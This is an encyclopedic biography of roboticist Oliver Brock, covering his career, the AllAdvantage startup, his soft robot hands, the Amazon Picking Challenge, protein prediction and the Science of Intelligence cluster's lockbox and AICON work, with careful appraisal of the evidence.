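# Oliver Brock: career in robotics from Stanford to TU Berlin and Science of Intelligence

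## Education, posts and honors on the record

Oliver Brock is a German computer scientist and roboticist. He is a professor at the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin), where he heads the Robotics and Biology Laboratory (RBO), which works on how robots handle objects and on the structure of proteins. He has led Science of Intelligence (SCIoI), a Berlin research cluster whose members look for principles common to animal, human and artificial intelligence.

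### Degrees and posts

Brock earned his Diplom, then the standard first degree at German universities, in computer science at TU Berlin in 1993. He went on to earn a master's degree (1994) and a doctorate (2000) in the same subject at Stanford University. The dates come from the curriculum vitae on TU Berlin's *Professor Dr. Oliver Brock*, and *Oliver Brock*, a short biography from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives the same dates.

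At Stanford he tried evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a solution by varying it and keeping the better variants, before he changed to robotics. His mentor was the roboticist Oussama Khatib, and he worked on robot control and motion planning, which means computing a collision-free path from one position to another. This account comes from *What makes Intelligence*, a profile that the Science of Intelligence cluster wrote about its own spokesperson after he gave a TED talk in Vienna in October 2024. The profile is a friendly source and is unreliable on one point of chronology (see below).

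Brock was a lecturer and research scientist at Rice University in 2000, then a research associate and scientific consultant at Stanford from 2001 to 2002. DLR's biography lists his time at both universities as postdoctoral positions, though his job titles suggest more varied roles. He became an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2002 and an associate professor there in 2008. In 2009 he returned to TU Berlin, where he has been a professor since.

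### AllAdvantage, 1999–2001

Brock's CV also lists a job outside robotics. From 1999 to 2001 he was co-founder and chief technology officer of AllAdvantage.com, a company in Hayward, California, that paid people to look at advertisements while they browsed the web. According to *Jim Jorgensen*, an episode of Paleo Ad Tech, a podcast on the history of online advertising, the idea came from a Stanford student, Johannes Pohle, who pitched it to Jorgensen, an entrepreneur then teaching at Stanford's business school. Brock, a friend of Pohle's, and another student, Carl Anderson, joined them to make a group of four.

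Members installed the Viewbar, a strip about an inch high at the edge of the screen that recorded which sites they visited and showed a new advertisement about every 20 seconds. They earned 50 cents an hour, at first for up to 40 hours a month, plus smaller commissions on the hours of people they had recruited. By the time Internet News published *AllAdvantage*, an early portrait of the company, the monthly cap had dropped to 25 hours and the company had four million members. According to the same article, Brock had also developed robot techniques at a firm called Nomadic Technologies and founded Germany's first snowboard factory, neither of which the academic biographies mention.

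Investors put $1.8 million into AllAdvantage in May 1999 and $31 million that September, and the total eventually reached $175 million. By March 2000 the company had more than 1,000 employees and was preparing a stock listing at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Then technology shares fell, and advertising rates fell with them. Hellmann, Mariani and Spenner (2001) write in *AllAdvantage*, a Stanford business school teaching case, that the underwriters had pushed the company toward a growth plan that would burn $600 million and take three years to reach a profit. In mid-July 2000 the company postponed the listing indefinitely.

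By then the company was paying out more than three dollars for each dollar it took in, though sources differ on the amounts. Paleo Ad Tech lists $14 million in advertising income and almost $50 million in payments for July 2000. IT World Canada reported $9.1 million in advertising revenue and $32.7 million paid to members, for an unspecified period before the company shelved the listing. The $14 million looks too high for a single month. Paleo Ad Tech also has revenue per active user peaking at just over $2 in March 2000, with about a fifth of some eight million members active. If that is a monthly rate, revenue was little more than $3 million a month, so the July figures may cover a longer period, perhaps a quarter.

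AllAdvantage closed its website and ended the payments on 1 February 2001, as KDnuggets' *AllAdvantage.com Shuts its Doors* (2001) reported the next day. The company blamed changes in the advertising and capital markets. The company itself lasted a little longer than its website. Five days later, in Internet News' *Lacking Business Model, Phones, AllAdvantage "Still In Business"* (2001), a consultant the board had hired insisted that the firm was still in business and would move into a new area. Paleo Ad Tech estimates that investors lost over $100 million.

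Brock most likely helped to found AllAdvantage as a doctoral student, finished his degree while the company was growing, and went back to research as it failed. His TU Berlin CV lists him at AllAdvantage from 1999, a year before his Stanford degree, and still there in 2000, when he was also at Rice. Zonebourse's *Oliver Brock*, a page on an investor website, lists him as chief technology officer from March 1999, with doctoral work continuing until November of that year. Zonebourse is weak evidence alone, since it also dates his departure from the company to October 2008, more than seven years after it closed, but it agrees with the CV that the job and the doctorate overlapped. The three founding dates in circulation (February, March and April 1999) also fall before he completed the doctorate. These dates contradict SCIoI's profile, which places the start-up after the doctorate, as a brief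 detour that taught Brock his true passion was fundamental research.

The CV covers all of this in a single line. A CV is good evidence for things that an employer, a university or a prize committee can confirm, mainly titles and dates, but poor evidence for how the work went or who did it. The title "Co-Founder and Chief Technology Officer" does not show that the company collapsed or how much of the Viewbar was Brock's own work. His share of that work is not clear from the press coverage either.

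### The Humboldt Professorship and the laboratory

Brock returned to Berlin on an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a German award that funds a university to bring in a leading researcher from abroad. Researchers cannot apply themselves and must be nominated by a German university. According to the Humboldt Foundation's official explanation of the program, the award was worth €5 million in experimental disciplines and €3.5 million in theoretical ones until the October 2025 selection round. It has since risen to as much as €10 million. Brock's was worth €5 million, according to TU Berlin's press release of 15 October 2008 (*TUB*, 2008).

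The sum finances the first five years of a professorship (seven under the new rules), and most of it usually goes into research staff and laboratory equipment. At most €250,000 a year may top up the winner's salary. The university has to explain in its nomination how it will pay for the post afterwards. Like Brock, about half of the winners are Germans returning from abroad.

The Humboldt Foundation lists Brock's professorship under 2008, whereas TU Berlin's CV has it under 2009. Both dates are right because selection and appointment are separate steps. The foundation's committee chooses the candidates, who then negotiate with the university for up to eight months and receive no award if the talks fail. According to the October 2008 press release, Brock had won but was still negotiating. His sponsorship began on 1 July 2009.

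On the foundation's website, the nominators describe Brock as a pioneer of artificial intelligence for a coming generation of autonomous robots capable of complicated reactions and sequences of movement. They name medicine, space travel and radiation accidents as possible uses. At TU Berlin he was to build up this line of research and drive partnerships with other academic institutions and with industry. Kurt Kutzler, then the university's president, said in the press release that Brock, at 38, already had a major part in shaping American funding policy for robotics. Günter Hommel, the professor who had supervised Brock's Diplom thesis, said that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) kept drawing on Brock's expertise. These people were trying to recruit him at the time, so their statements should carry about as much weight as a good letter of recommendation.

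It is not entirely clear whether Brock founded the Robotics and Biology Laboratory in Berlin or brought it from Amherst. In early 2006 he co-directed two laboratories in Amherst, the Laboratory for Perceptual Robotics and the Bioinformatics Research Laboratory, so he was combining robotics and biology before the move. The name "Robotics and Biology Laboratory" appears in the German institutional records only in connection with TU Berlin, but none of them gives a founding date, and Brock may already have used the name during his last years in Massachusetts. The group in its present form is a Berlin institution. Brock turned to soft robotics there, building robots from flexible materials that adapt their shape on contact, and the laboratory produced its first soft hand in 2013. Himmelrath notes in *Humboldt Professor Oliver Brock*, an article for the foundation's magazine, that Brock continued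 to head the laboratory after the sponsorship ended.

### Honors and offices

Brock's honors reward rather different things, from a plan for future work to the result of a contest.

| Year | Honor | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | NSF CAREER award | A research plan by a professor early in the career |
| 2008–2009 | Alexander von Humboldt Professorship | Standing in the field, and a university's plan for the post |
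| 2011 | Most Active Technical Committee Award, IEEE Robotics and Automation Society | The work of a committee on mobile manipulation |
| 2012 | Best poster, CASP 10 | A presentation at a recurring contest in protein structure prediction |
| 2014 | Second and third places, CASP 11 | Accuracy in two categories of the same contest |
| 2014 | Best Student Paper, Robotics: Science and Systems | A paper with Raphael Deimel |
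| 2015 | First place, Amazon Picking Challenge | A robot's performance in a warehouse task |
| 2016 | Best Systems Paper, Robotics: Science and Systems | A paper on a working system |
| 2018 | IEEE Fellow | Contributions over a career |

The CAREER award was worth $480,000 over five years. Brock proposed to study how a robot can generate movements that satisfy several constraints at once, and how it can use sensing to keep track of its surroundings. The long-term aim was to build machines that perform everyday human tasks safely and without help. Reviewers in 2006 thought the plan worth funding, but the award does not show whether it worked.

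The rank of Fellow at the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, recognizes past work. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *2018 IEEE RAS Fellow Class Announced* lists Brock among twelve new Fellows whom the society itself had evaluated. He received the rank, effective 1 January 2018, "for contributions to mobile manipulation and grasping". Mobile manipulation is the handling of objects by a robot arm that can also move around. Of all the entries, this one is the strongest evidence of how other roboticists see him, and it concerns his work with robots, not proteins. Oddly, it is missing from TU Berlin's CV, which still lists Brock as a Senior Member, the grade below. The awards on that page stop at 2016 although its publications run to 2024, so it is not safe to assume the list is complete.

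From 2012 until 2019 he was also president of the Robotics: Science and Systems Foundation, the body behind the annual conference of that name, according to AIDAQ's *Prof Dr Oliver Brock*, a speaker biography for an event at which he gave a keynote. His editorial work has included *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* from 2007 to 2009, the *International Journal of Robotics Research* since 2010 and *Autonomous Robots* since 2011. The presidency and the editorial work reflect colleagues' trust more than any particular result. Inside TU Berlin he chaired the Department of Computer Engineering and Microelectronics from 2013 to 2015. The CV also lists him as director of a study track called Science of Intelligence since 2011, years before the research cluster of that name existed.

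### Present roles

In August 2026, AIDAQ's biography of Brock still gave his title as Alexander von Humboldt Professor of Robotics at TU Berlin. If the sponsorship ran for the usual five years, its funding had ended more than a decade earlier.

Sources differ on his title at SCIoI. SCIoI is a Cluster of Excellence, a large university research group that the German federal and state governments fund for seven years at a time through a competition. In December 2025, the project database of the German Research Foundation (DFG), which administers that funding, listed him as the cluster's spokesperson (*Professor Dr. Oliver Brock*). Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Science of Intelligence* still gave him that title in May 2026, and according to AIDAQ he "directs" the cluster. The cluster's own staff page, *Oliver Brock*, called him "SCIoI Spokesperson" in April 2024 but only "Principal Investigator"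 in August 2026.

The change could mean that he has handed over the post, or only that someone redesigned the page. The second seems more likely, because no announcement of a successor is on record and most of the 2026 pages still have him in charge. However, biographies of this kind often go unrevised for years, so those pages may be out of date. The cluster is also winding down in its present form. It lost its bid for renewal in May 2025 and, as the Berlin Senate told a member of the state parliament in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Entscheidungen im Exzellenzwettbewerb* (2025), has transitional funding until 2027.

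Brock has a looser link to the Robotics Institute Germany, a federally funded network of robotics centers. TU Berlin is one of its ten universities, according to TUM's *Ministry of Education and Research funds top robotics consortium in Germany*. The network's spokesperson is Tamim Asfour of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. There is no record of Brock holding an office in the network, but he opened its weekly online lecture series with a talk listed in Science of Intelligence's *Latest Past Events* as "Robotics and AI Will Never Feel the Same Again".

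## Robots and experiments, from Stanford to Berlin

Brock's papers provide some of the information missing from his CV. Most of his robotics research deals with how robots can act when their information about their surroundings is incomplete or already out of date. A robot in a home or a warehouse has to do this, unlike a factory robot, which repeats fixed movements among fixed objects.

### Elastic strips

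As a doctoral student, Brock worked with Khatib on robots that have to keep moving while things around them change. Motion planning takes too long to repeat every time someone walks past. A control program reacts many times a second, but only to what is nearby, so it can steer the robot into a dead end. In *Integrated Planning and Execution*, Brock and Khatib (2000) combined planning and control by treating a planned path like a rubber band that obstacles push aside.

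*Elastic Strips* (2002), a longer article by the same two authors, gives the details. The program stores the path as a row of robot postures and fills the free space around each with overlapping spheres that reach as far as the nearest obstacle. An obstacle that comes within a set distance d₀ pushes the path away with a force k(d₀ − d), which grows as the gap d shrinks. Virtual springs between neighboring postures pull the path back once the obstacle is gone. The program is fast because it does not have to search every combination of joint angles. On a 400 MHz PC, the 2000 version updated the path of a robot with nine degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving, such as turning one joint) about ten times a second.

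A robot with more joints than its task needs can also avoid an obstacle without interrupting the task. For this, Brock and Khatib used a control law from Khatib's earlier work:

Γ = JᵀF + NᵀΓₚ

Γ lists the torques, or turning forces, that the motors apply, one for each joint. F is the force and torque that the task requires at the hand. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speed, and its transpose, Jᵀ, converts a force at the hand into joint torques. Γₚ lists the torques that would produce some desired posture, such as one with the elbow well away from a person. Nᵀ removes the part of Γₚ that would disturb the hand.

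The filter works because it accounts for the robot's inertia. N equals I − J̄J, where I is the identity matrix and J̄ = A⁻¹JᵀΛ. A describes the inertia of the joints, and Λ = (JA⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹ is the resulting inertia at the hand. Leaving aside gravity and the effects of speed, torques Γ accelerate the hand by JA⁻¹Γ. For the filtered torques NᵀΓₚ, the acceleration is JA⁻¹Γₚ − (JA⁻¹Jᵀ)ΛJA⁻¹Γₚ. Since (JA⁻¹Jᵀ)Λ is the identity matrix, the two terms cancel and the acceleration is zero.

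For example, an arm with a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist might have to hold a cup level while moving in a vertical plane. The tilt of the cup is the sum of the three joint angles, so J = (1, 1, 1). If every joint has an inertia of one unit and none affects the others, Nᵀ subtracts the average of the three torques from each. If a person comes close to the elbow and avoiding them requires a torque of 3 at the shoulder, then Γₚ = (3, 0, 0). The average is 1, so Nᵀ leaves (2, −1, −1). The shoulder still swings the arm away, while the elbow and wrist turn back by the same total amount, keeping the cup level. If the cup had already tipped a little and needed a correcting torque F of 0.5, JᵀF would add 0.5 at every joint, giving (2.5, −0.5, −0.5). The cup can still drift sideways, because the task covers only its tilt. To hold the cup in one place as well and still avoid the person, the arm would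 need a fourth joint.

The filter weakens the avoiding movement, and at some point safety has to come before the task. Brock and Khatib's program therefore calculates the ratio of the size of the filtered torques to that of the original ones. In one experiment they set the limit at 0.8, below which the robot suspended its task and used all its joints to get out of the way. The ratio in the cup example is about 0.82, just above that limit, so the arm would still keep the cup level.

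They tested the method at Stanford on a real robot with a six-jointed arm on a wheeled base. The hand had to follow a straight line while the base avoided a small mobile robot, which it detected with a laser scanner. The hand generally stayed within 2 mm of the line. In the run with the limit of 0.8, the base swerved about 0.6 m before the robot suspended the line-following task. The hand then strayed more than 0.2 m from the line and returned to it after the obstacle passed.

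The article's abstract also mentions experiments on a humanoid robot with 34 degrees of freedom, but this robot was simulated. It ducked under a descending beam, and the simulation left out the mechanics of walking. The result therefore shows that the computation can handle many joints, but it does not show whether a real robot would have stayed upright.

Elastic strips can bend a path but cannot find a new one. If someone shuts a door on its path, the robot has to plan again, so fast planners still mattered. In 2001 Brock and Lydia Kavraki, a roboticist at Rice University, published a planner that first solves a simpler problem in physical space and uses the answer to guide the search for joint movements. It came close to real-time speed, but it assumes some clearance around the robot and can fail to find a path even when one exists.

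### Pushing objects to find their joints

At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Brock's group built UMan, a robot with a wheeled base (three degrees of freedom), an arm (seven) and a three-fingered hand (four). In *The UMass Mobile Manipulator UMan*, Katz, Horrell and colleagues explain that they bought most of the parts off the shelf because they had concluded that existing hardware was good enough and the main problem was software. NASA researchers had already carried out complex maintenance on a model of the Hubble telescope by steering a robot remotely. UMan used the same control law as the Stanford robot. It was to use elastic roadmaps to find its way around obstacles, a newer method that the group had so far tried only in simulation.

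Dov Katz, one of Brock's doctoral students, used UMan to study objects with moving parts. A picture of a closed pair of scissors does not show where the blades pivot. In *Manipulating articulated objects with interactive perception*, Katz and Brock (2008) had the robot push the object and observe what moved.

An overhead webcam tracked 500 distinctive points in the scene. During a push, the distance between two points usually changes unless they are on the same rigid part. The program linked every pair of points whose distance stayed nearly constant, then split the resulting network wherever only a few links held it together. Each remaining cluster was a rigid part. Points that belonged to two clusters marked a hinge, and two parts that only slid past each other had a sliding joint. The camera lost about half of the points during a push and tracked half of the rest badly, but the poorly tracked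 points formed few stable links and dropped out.

Katz and Brock used five objects: scissors, shears, pliers, a stapler, and a wooden toy with two hinges and a sliding joint. They ran at least 30 trials with each, from different starting positions, and the program found the right joints every time. UMan then used the results to set the four tools to a right angle.

This is a strong result on a narrow task. Even with 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate for any one object could still be almost 10%. The setup also made the task easier, since the push was a recorded movement and the objects lay on a table in full view of the camera, with joints that moved in a single plane. Katz, Orthey and Brock later extended the method to three-dimensional structures in *Interactive Perception of Articulated Objects*. Katz, Kazemi and colleagues (2013) continued the work at Carnegie Mellon University,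 using a camera that also measures depth, in *Interactive Segmentation, Tracking, and Kinematic Modeling of Unknown 3D Articulated Objects*.

Katz and Brock gave the Robotics and Biology Laboratory in Amherst as their address in the 2008 paper, so Brock brought the name with him to Berlin. The Amherst and Berlin groups also overlapped. In *Interactive Perception of Articulated Objects for Autonomous Manipulation*, the thesis he wrote under Brock, Katz (2011) thanks Clemens Eppner, Sebastian Höfer and Roberto Martín-Martín, who later helped build the Berlin robot for Amazon's contest.

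### Soft hands

In Berlin, Brock began to treat the hardware as something he could change. A conventional grasping program calculates where each finger should touch an object, which requires an accurate model of both the object and the hand. His laboratory wanted instead to "outsource control to the hardware", in the words of TU Berlin's *Soft Hands*. This meant giving up full control of the hand's posture and exact knowledge of the points of contact.

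Raphael Deimel and Brock made the fingers out of hollow silicone. A fabric that cannot stretch runs along the underside, so when air flows in, only the upper side lengthens and the finger curls. Thread wound around the finger keeps it from swelling sideways. The air pressure determines how strongly the finger bends, but the object also affects its final shape. The part of the finger that touches a surface stops, and the rest keeps bending until it also makes contact. If the robot slightly misjudges the object's position, the finger takes a slightly different shape and may still hold on.

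The first RBO Hand had three pairs of these fingers and a flexible rubber sheet for a palm. Deimel and Brock (2013), in *A compliant hand based on a novel pneumatic actuator*, tried it on objects as different as water bottles, eyeglasses and fabric. RBO Hand 2 followed in 2014. It weighs 178 grams and looks more like a human hand, with four fingers, a thumb and a palm that moves the thumb across. Deimel and Brock (2016), in *A novel type of compliant and underactuated robotic hand for dexterous grasping*, tested it on the Feix taxonomy, a list of 33 ways people hold things. The hand managed 31 of them, each three times in a row. It failed at holding a light tool, which slipped out, and at using scissors.

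The hand did this with only four control channels for its seven air-filled parts. Its postures still varied in more than four independent ways, and Deimel and Brock attribute the extra variety to contact with the objects. This supports the idea that soft material can replace some of the control.

The experimenter tuned the air pressures for each grasp by trial and error, then held the object in what seemed the best place while the fingers closed, so the test did not show that a robot could pick up 31 kinds of object by itself. Deimel and Brock chose this set-up to evaluate the hand separately from cameras and planning software. They also list the hand's drawbacks: the grip is not very stiff, the payload is about half a kilogram, and the same command can lead to different final postures.

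Its successor, described in *RBO Hand 3* (2022), has much finer control, with 16 independently driven movements. Its fingers can spread, and each has two air chambers. The laboratory designed the hand to handle objects as well as grasp them. This probably explains the increase, since four channels may be enough to grasp an object but not to move it between the fingers.

### Protein structure and the CASP test

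Brock's group also applied its search methods to proteins. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape resembles planning the movement of a robot with very many joints. Schneider and Brock (2014), in *Combining Physicochemical and Evolutionary Information for Protein Contact Prediction*, predicted which parts of the chain end up close together. The group's web server, RBO Aleph, used these contacts to narrow the search for the whole shape. In 2014 it took part in CASP 11, a blind test in which entrants predict unpublished structures. Mabrouk, Putz and colleagues (2015), in *RBO Aleph*, report rankings that vary considerably with the measure. On 40 protein sections with no known relative to use as a template, the server came first by average score and third by total score. Across all categories it came seventh and nineteenth respectively. Its contact predictions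 ranked first for medium and long distances together but seventh for long distances alone, which Schneider and Brock consider the most valuable kind. The second and third places on Brock's CV presumably come from another way of counting. AI has since transformed the field. In *Evaluation of AI-Predicted GH11 Xylanase Models Against a Previously Unreported Experimental Structure* (2026), AlphaFold and two other AI systems reproduced the overall fold of a newly measured protein, with differences only in local details.

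### The Amazon Picking Challenge

The laboratory's robots faced a similar outside test at Amazon's contest in Seattle in May 2015. A robot had 20 minutes to move 12 products from the 12 bins of a warehouse shelf into a container without human help. The teams knew the 25 possible products in advance and received a list of what was in each bin, but they weren't told how the items lay. According to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016), a correct item earned 10 to 20 points, depending on how crowded its bin was, plus up to three for difficult products. Teams lost points for dropped, damaged and wrong items. The maximum score was 190.

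The Berlin team, seven graduate students and one undergraduate, mounted a seven-jointed arm on a wheeled base, using the same models of arm and base as in UMan. The arm ended in a vacuum cleaner nozzle with a suction cup, attached to an ordinary vacuum cleaner, rather than a soft hand. *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge* (Eppner, Höfer and colleagues, 2016) first described the system, and a shorter version of the paper followed in 2017. The robot approached an object from above or from the side and pushed against it until its sensors registered contact. Its control program had 50 possible transitions between actions, 34 of which dealt with errors.

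The robot picked ten correct items and one wrong one and scored 148 points. MIT came second with 88, and Team Grizzly, from Oakland University and the company Dataspeed, came third with 35. Half of the 26 teams finished without a positive score, and the reporter for Robohub's *Team RBO from Berlin wins Amazon Picking Challenge convincingly* (2015) spent most of the time watching idle robots. Brock co-wrote Correll and colleagues' survey, but so did two of the organizers, and the Robohub article gives the same three scores.

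Even the winning robot picked only about 30 items an hour and failed at 16% of them, whereas a person could do a harder version of the job at about 400 an hour with hardly any mistakes. These figures are from 2015 and are no guide to what warehouse robots can do now.

Researchers have less control over a contest than over a laboratory demonstration. In the tests of UMan and the soft hand, Brock's group chose the objects and conditions and could adjust the set-up until it worked. In Seattle, the organizers chose the products, and each team drew one of five shelf arrangements shortly before its run. Every part of the robot also had to work at the same time. One team did well in the warm-ups but finished with 11 points after the vacuum hose wrapped around the robot's arm in the scored run.

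But a single run depends a lot on luck, so the Berlin team repeated the task with the same robot, twice for each of the five arrangements. Eppner and colleagues report an average of 117.6 points over these ten runs, with a standard deviation of 29.2, which puts the contest score about one standard deviation above the average. Only one run, with 72 points, would have put the team in second place. The team probably deserved to win, though by a smaller margin.

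The repeats also showed why attempts failed, which the contest score could not. The robot succeeded in 85 of 120 attempts. It misidentified an object or its outline 13 times. Nine times a bulky object got stuck on the way out, usually a large box that the robot would have had to tilt. The robot missed small spark plugs in nine out of ten attempts. It failed twice because it knocked over a bottle of glue, and twice because suction could not hold a wire-mesh pencil cup.

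Eppner and colleagues drew four design trade-offs from the project. They admit none is new, but think roboticists should state openly where their systems fall on each.

| Trade-off | What the Berlin team did | What the failures suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules or tight integration | Used some standard software, but fitted recognition, grasping and hardware to one another | Integrate recognition further, to rule out physically impossible positions |
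| Computation or physical design | Used suction and a mobile base to make the calculations simpler | Add a mechanical or magnetic gripper for the pencil cup |
| Planning or feedback | Relied on sensors and contact, with almost no planning | Plan how to tilt large boxes; use more feedback for small items |
| General methods or assumptions | Assumed a known shelf and known contents when looking for objects | No specific change |

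The team believed its choices on these four points were crucial to its success, because they differed from those of most other entrants. For example, about 80% of the teams used motion planning, but the winner did not. Brock also co-wrote a more cautious paper with Correll and colleagues. They point out that the shelf was easy for people to reach into, so a robot had few obstacles to plan around. Team Grizzly also came third with planning and no reactive control, and Correll and colleagues conclude that the results do not show which approach is better.

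Robohub quotes Brock as saying after the contest that the win was a showcase for "mobile manipulation as a winning approach to industrial manipulation". The same caution applies to this claim, because MIT came second with a large fixed arm, and Correll and colleagues expect fixed arms to have an advantage once speed matters.

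## The Science of Intelligence research cluster

TU Berlin and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin bid jointly for SCIoI, which won funding as a Cluster of Excellence in September 2018, with Brock as spokesperson, and started work in 2019. Humboldt-Universität lists four partner institutions in the region: the Charité hospital, Freie Universität Berlin, the University of Potsdam and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. According to SCIoI, the cluster brought together more than 130 researchers over almost seven years, from twelve disciplines including biology, psychology, computer science and philosophy. Brock mixed so many fields because he thinks perception, thinking and action depend on one another too closely to be studied separately.

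### Understanding by building

The cluster calls its method the synthetic approach, or the "analytic-synthetic loop". Biologists or psychologists first study how an animal or a person does something. Engineers then build a robot or write a program that should do the same thing in the same way. If the machine fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the researchers have something new to look for. If the machine works, its design becomes a hypothesis about the animal or person that they can test. The machine also gives the disciplines a common language, since a psychologist and an engineer who mean different things by "attention" can still examine the same program.

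SCIoI's *Current DFG Cluster funding concludes* gives grasping as an example of the cluster's method. Researchers found that people use contact when they pick things up, engineers built robots that did the same, and the resulting hand led to a new hypothesis about how people handle tools. The lockbox puzzle is a better test of the method because its researchers have published more about what went wrong.

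### Cockatoos, people and robots

A lockbox is a puzzle with moving parts that block one another, so they have to be moved in the right order. Oxford University's *Cockatoos 'pick' puzzle box locks* describes a 2013 experiment in which ten untrained Goffin's cockatoos, an Indonesian parrot species, could see a nut behind a door with five interlocking devices. One bird, Pipin, opened all five without help in less than two hours.

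Brock's laboratory began working on the lockbox puzzle before the cluster existed. In 2017 Baum, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Opening a Lockbox through Physical Exploration*, compared five ways for a robot to choose which part to try next. One was to pick the action expected to change the robot's estimates about the locks the most. Working with real robots showed that the group's earlier simulations were unrealistic in letting a robot move several parts at once and tell whether a part was locked without touching it. The team also found that differences in how a robot explored could come from its starting assumptions as well as from its strategy, so a robot that opens the box does not show how a cockatoo does it.

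The cluster's own lockbox project ran from 2019 to 2024. Brock led it with Alex Kacelnik, a zoologist at Oxford, and Alice Auersperg, who studies animal cognition in Vienna. In *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin's Cockatoos*, Baum, Rössler and colleagues (2024) gave three cockatoos a shorter puzzle. The birds had already learned to push a bar aside and open a door. In this puzzle, a wheel blocked the bar, so they had to turn the wheel to the right angle and pull it off.

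The researchers split the time a bird needed, T, into three factors:

T = M × E × Δ

E is the number of times the bird touched the part it needed to move next. M is the total number of touches divided by E, so it equals 1 if the bird never touched the wrong part. Δ is the average time between touches. A bird called Fini needed 1,994 seconds and 208 touches for her first solution, or one touch about every 9.6 seconds. Her last solution took 28 seconds and 13 touches, or one touch about every two seconds. She needed a sixteenth as many touches and made them about four and a half times as fast, so she was about 71 times faster overall.

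The formula shows what changed in each bird. Fini improved most in choosing the right part and in working faster, whereas another bird, Zozo, improved most in choosing the right part and in handling it. Because the formula is true by definition, it cannot show that the birds have three separate learning processes.

Baum and colleagues did not propose a model of how the birds learn. Instead they listed five things that any future model would have to explain:

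- All three factors improved, and they probably affected one another.
- The birds improved sharply after a single success, then slowly over many sessions. Gradual trial-and-error learning alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.
- Two birds paid less attention to the wheel again for a while after first solving the puzzle.
- At first the birds mostly treated the box as if the wheel were not there, so they probably did not work out the mechanics by looking.
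- Each bird improved in its own way.

With only three birds, this caution is sensible, but it also means that the project did not establish a robot model of the birds' behavior. According to SCIoI's *Intelligent kinematic problem solving*, the team had planned to use robots as models of the cockatoos but found that it first had to develop a method for comparing the two. A simple comparison with the data might not identify the correct model, even if it was among the candidates. *Mechanical problem solving in Goffin's cockatoos* (2024), a preprint of the bird study, notes that biological data did not support the mechanisms in an earlier lockbox robot. The birds did inspire the team to build robots that switch quickly between behaviors when something unexpected happens, and the team found that a fixed order of steps could do more harm than good.

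The loop progressed further in studies of people. Volunteers solved simulated lockboxes, and the laboratory turned their behavior into a search procedure for a robot. SCIoI's *When problem-solving gets physical* describes a related experiment in which people used an ordinary computer mouse, a mouse with a 2.5-second delay, or a device that they had to push and pull. They explored more efficiently when each move took longer, and most efficiently when it also took physical effort. A robot designer could use this finding, since a robot's moves also take time and energy. Other researchers have given lockboxes to mice. Boon (2025) found in *Mouse lockbox sequential mechanical decision making task* that the mice improved both their handling of the parts and their strategy.

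### Eight candidate principles

From projects like these, the cluster has drawn eight candidate "principles of intelligence", with a ninth in preparation. On SCIoI's list, intelligent systems:

- have parts that exchange information flexibly ("active interconnections");
- solve problems on several levels, for example partly in the brain and partly through the mechanics of the body, as the laboratory's soft hands do;
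- act through a constant interplay with their environment;
- change how they represent the world to suit the situation, the task and the goal;
- combine information from several senses at once;
- process information on several timescales at once;
- split a complex task into simpler problems and combine the solutions step by step;
- adapt their own structure to short-term needs and long-term changes.

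According to SCIoI, a candidate has to meet four conditions, including that it holds across tasks, environments and species and that it describes the process that produces behavior. The cluster regards this process as a kind of computation, an idea Brock sets out in *Intelligence as Computation* (2024). In that paper, computation includes what a body does mechanically as well as what a brain or a digital computer does.

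Brock calls the list a breakthrough and "a blueprint for defining, understanding, and creating intelligence". SCIoI's *Candidate Principles of Intelligence* is more careful, saying that the candidates still await independent confirmation and that an intelligent system need not have all of them. Brock also concedes that combining all the principles would not automatically produce intelligence. These qualifications make most of the principles hard to refute, because an intelligent system that lacks one would not count as a counterexample, and neither would an unintelligent system that has it. For instance, the Amazon robot of 2015 combined vision with touch and reacted constantly to its surroundings, but few people would call it intelligent.

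Active interconnections are easier to test, since the cluster believes that all intelligent systems have them. An interconnection is active if the information it passes on depends on the current state of the parts it connects. SCIoI's *Active Interconnections* contrasts this with cars and washing machines, whose connections merely transmit data. The contrast is doubtful, because a car's stability control brakes individual wheels depending on speed, steering and skid, which seems to fit the definition. The cluster would need to say how flexible a connection has to be to count as active.

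### The lockbox robot

The most direct test of active interconnections used the search procedure that the laboratory had taken from human players. In *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm with an RBO Hand 3 a lockbox with four moving parts. They added connections between the robot's perception, control and planning programs one at a time. The basic version opened the box in three of ten trials. The robot succeeded in nine when it could also move its camera for a better view of each handle before grasping it, and in all ten with every connection in place. The full version also solved a five-part box in all ten trials and kept working with up to two fingers disabled.

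With ten trials per version, the jump from three to nine is unlikely to be luck, but the difference between nine and ten means little. Most of the improvement came from one connection, so the experiment may show the value of a good view of the handle more than that of active interconnections in general. Another connection, which let the robot reuse learned movements, made no substantial difference.

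In simulation, Li and colleagues also compared their system with a neural network trained by trial and error over 10,000 practice rounds. The network solved 3.2% of the seven-part boxes, while both versions of their system solved all of them. The network was a weak baseline, however, because at each step it received only the current positions of the parts and the last part tried, with no record of earlier attempts. Their system kept lists of which parts were free and which were locked.

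When it applied for renewal, the cluster drew a broad conclusion from this study in SCIoI's *Preliminary and previous work*: that strongly modular systems, whose parts exchange little information, generalize poorly. But Li and colleagues stress that they tested the principle in a single system, and they designed every connection by hand for this one task.

### AICON: acting without a plan

AICON, short for Active InterCONnect, turns the principle into a general method for controlling robots. Mengers and Brock (2025) used it in *No Plan but Everything Under Control* for tasks that normally require planning. AICON goes further in the direction of the Amazon robot, which relied heavily on feedback and did almost no planning.

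An AICON system consists of estimators, each of which keeps a running estimate of one quantity, such as the position of a drawer handle. Active interconnections link the estimators so that they can correct one another. The designer writes the goal as a cost, g, which falls as the robot gets closer to it. The program then calculates how a small change in each motor command, a, would change the cost, and adjusts the command:

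aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − k∇g(aₜ)

The gradient ∇g points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and k sets the step size. The robot moves a little in the opposite direction, updates its estimates and recalculates.

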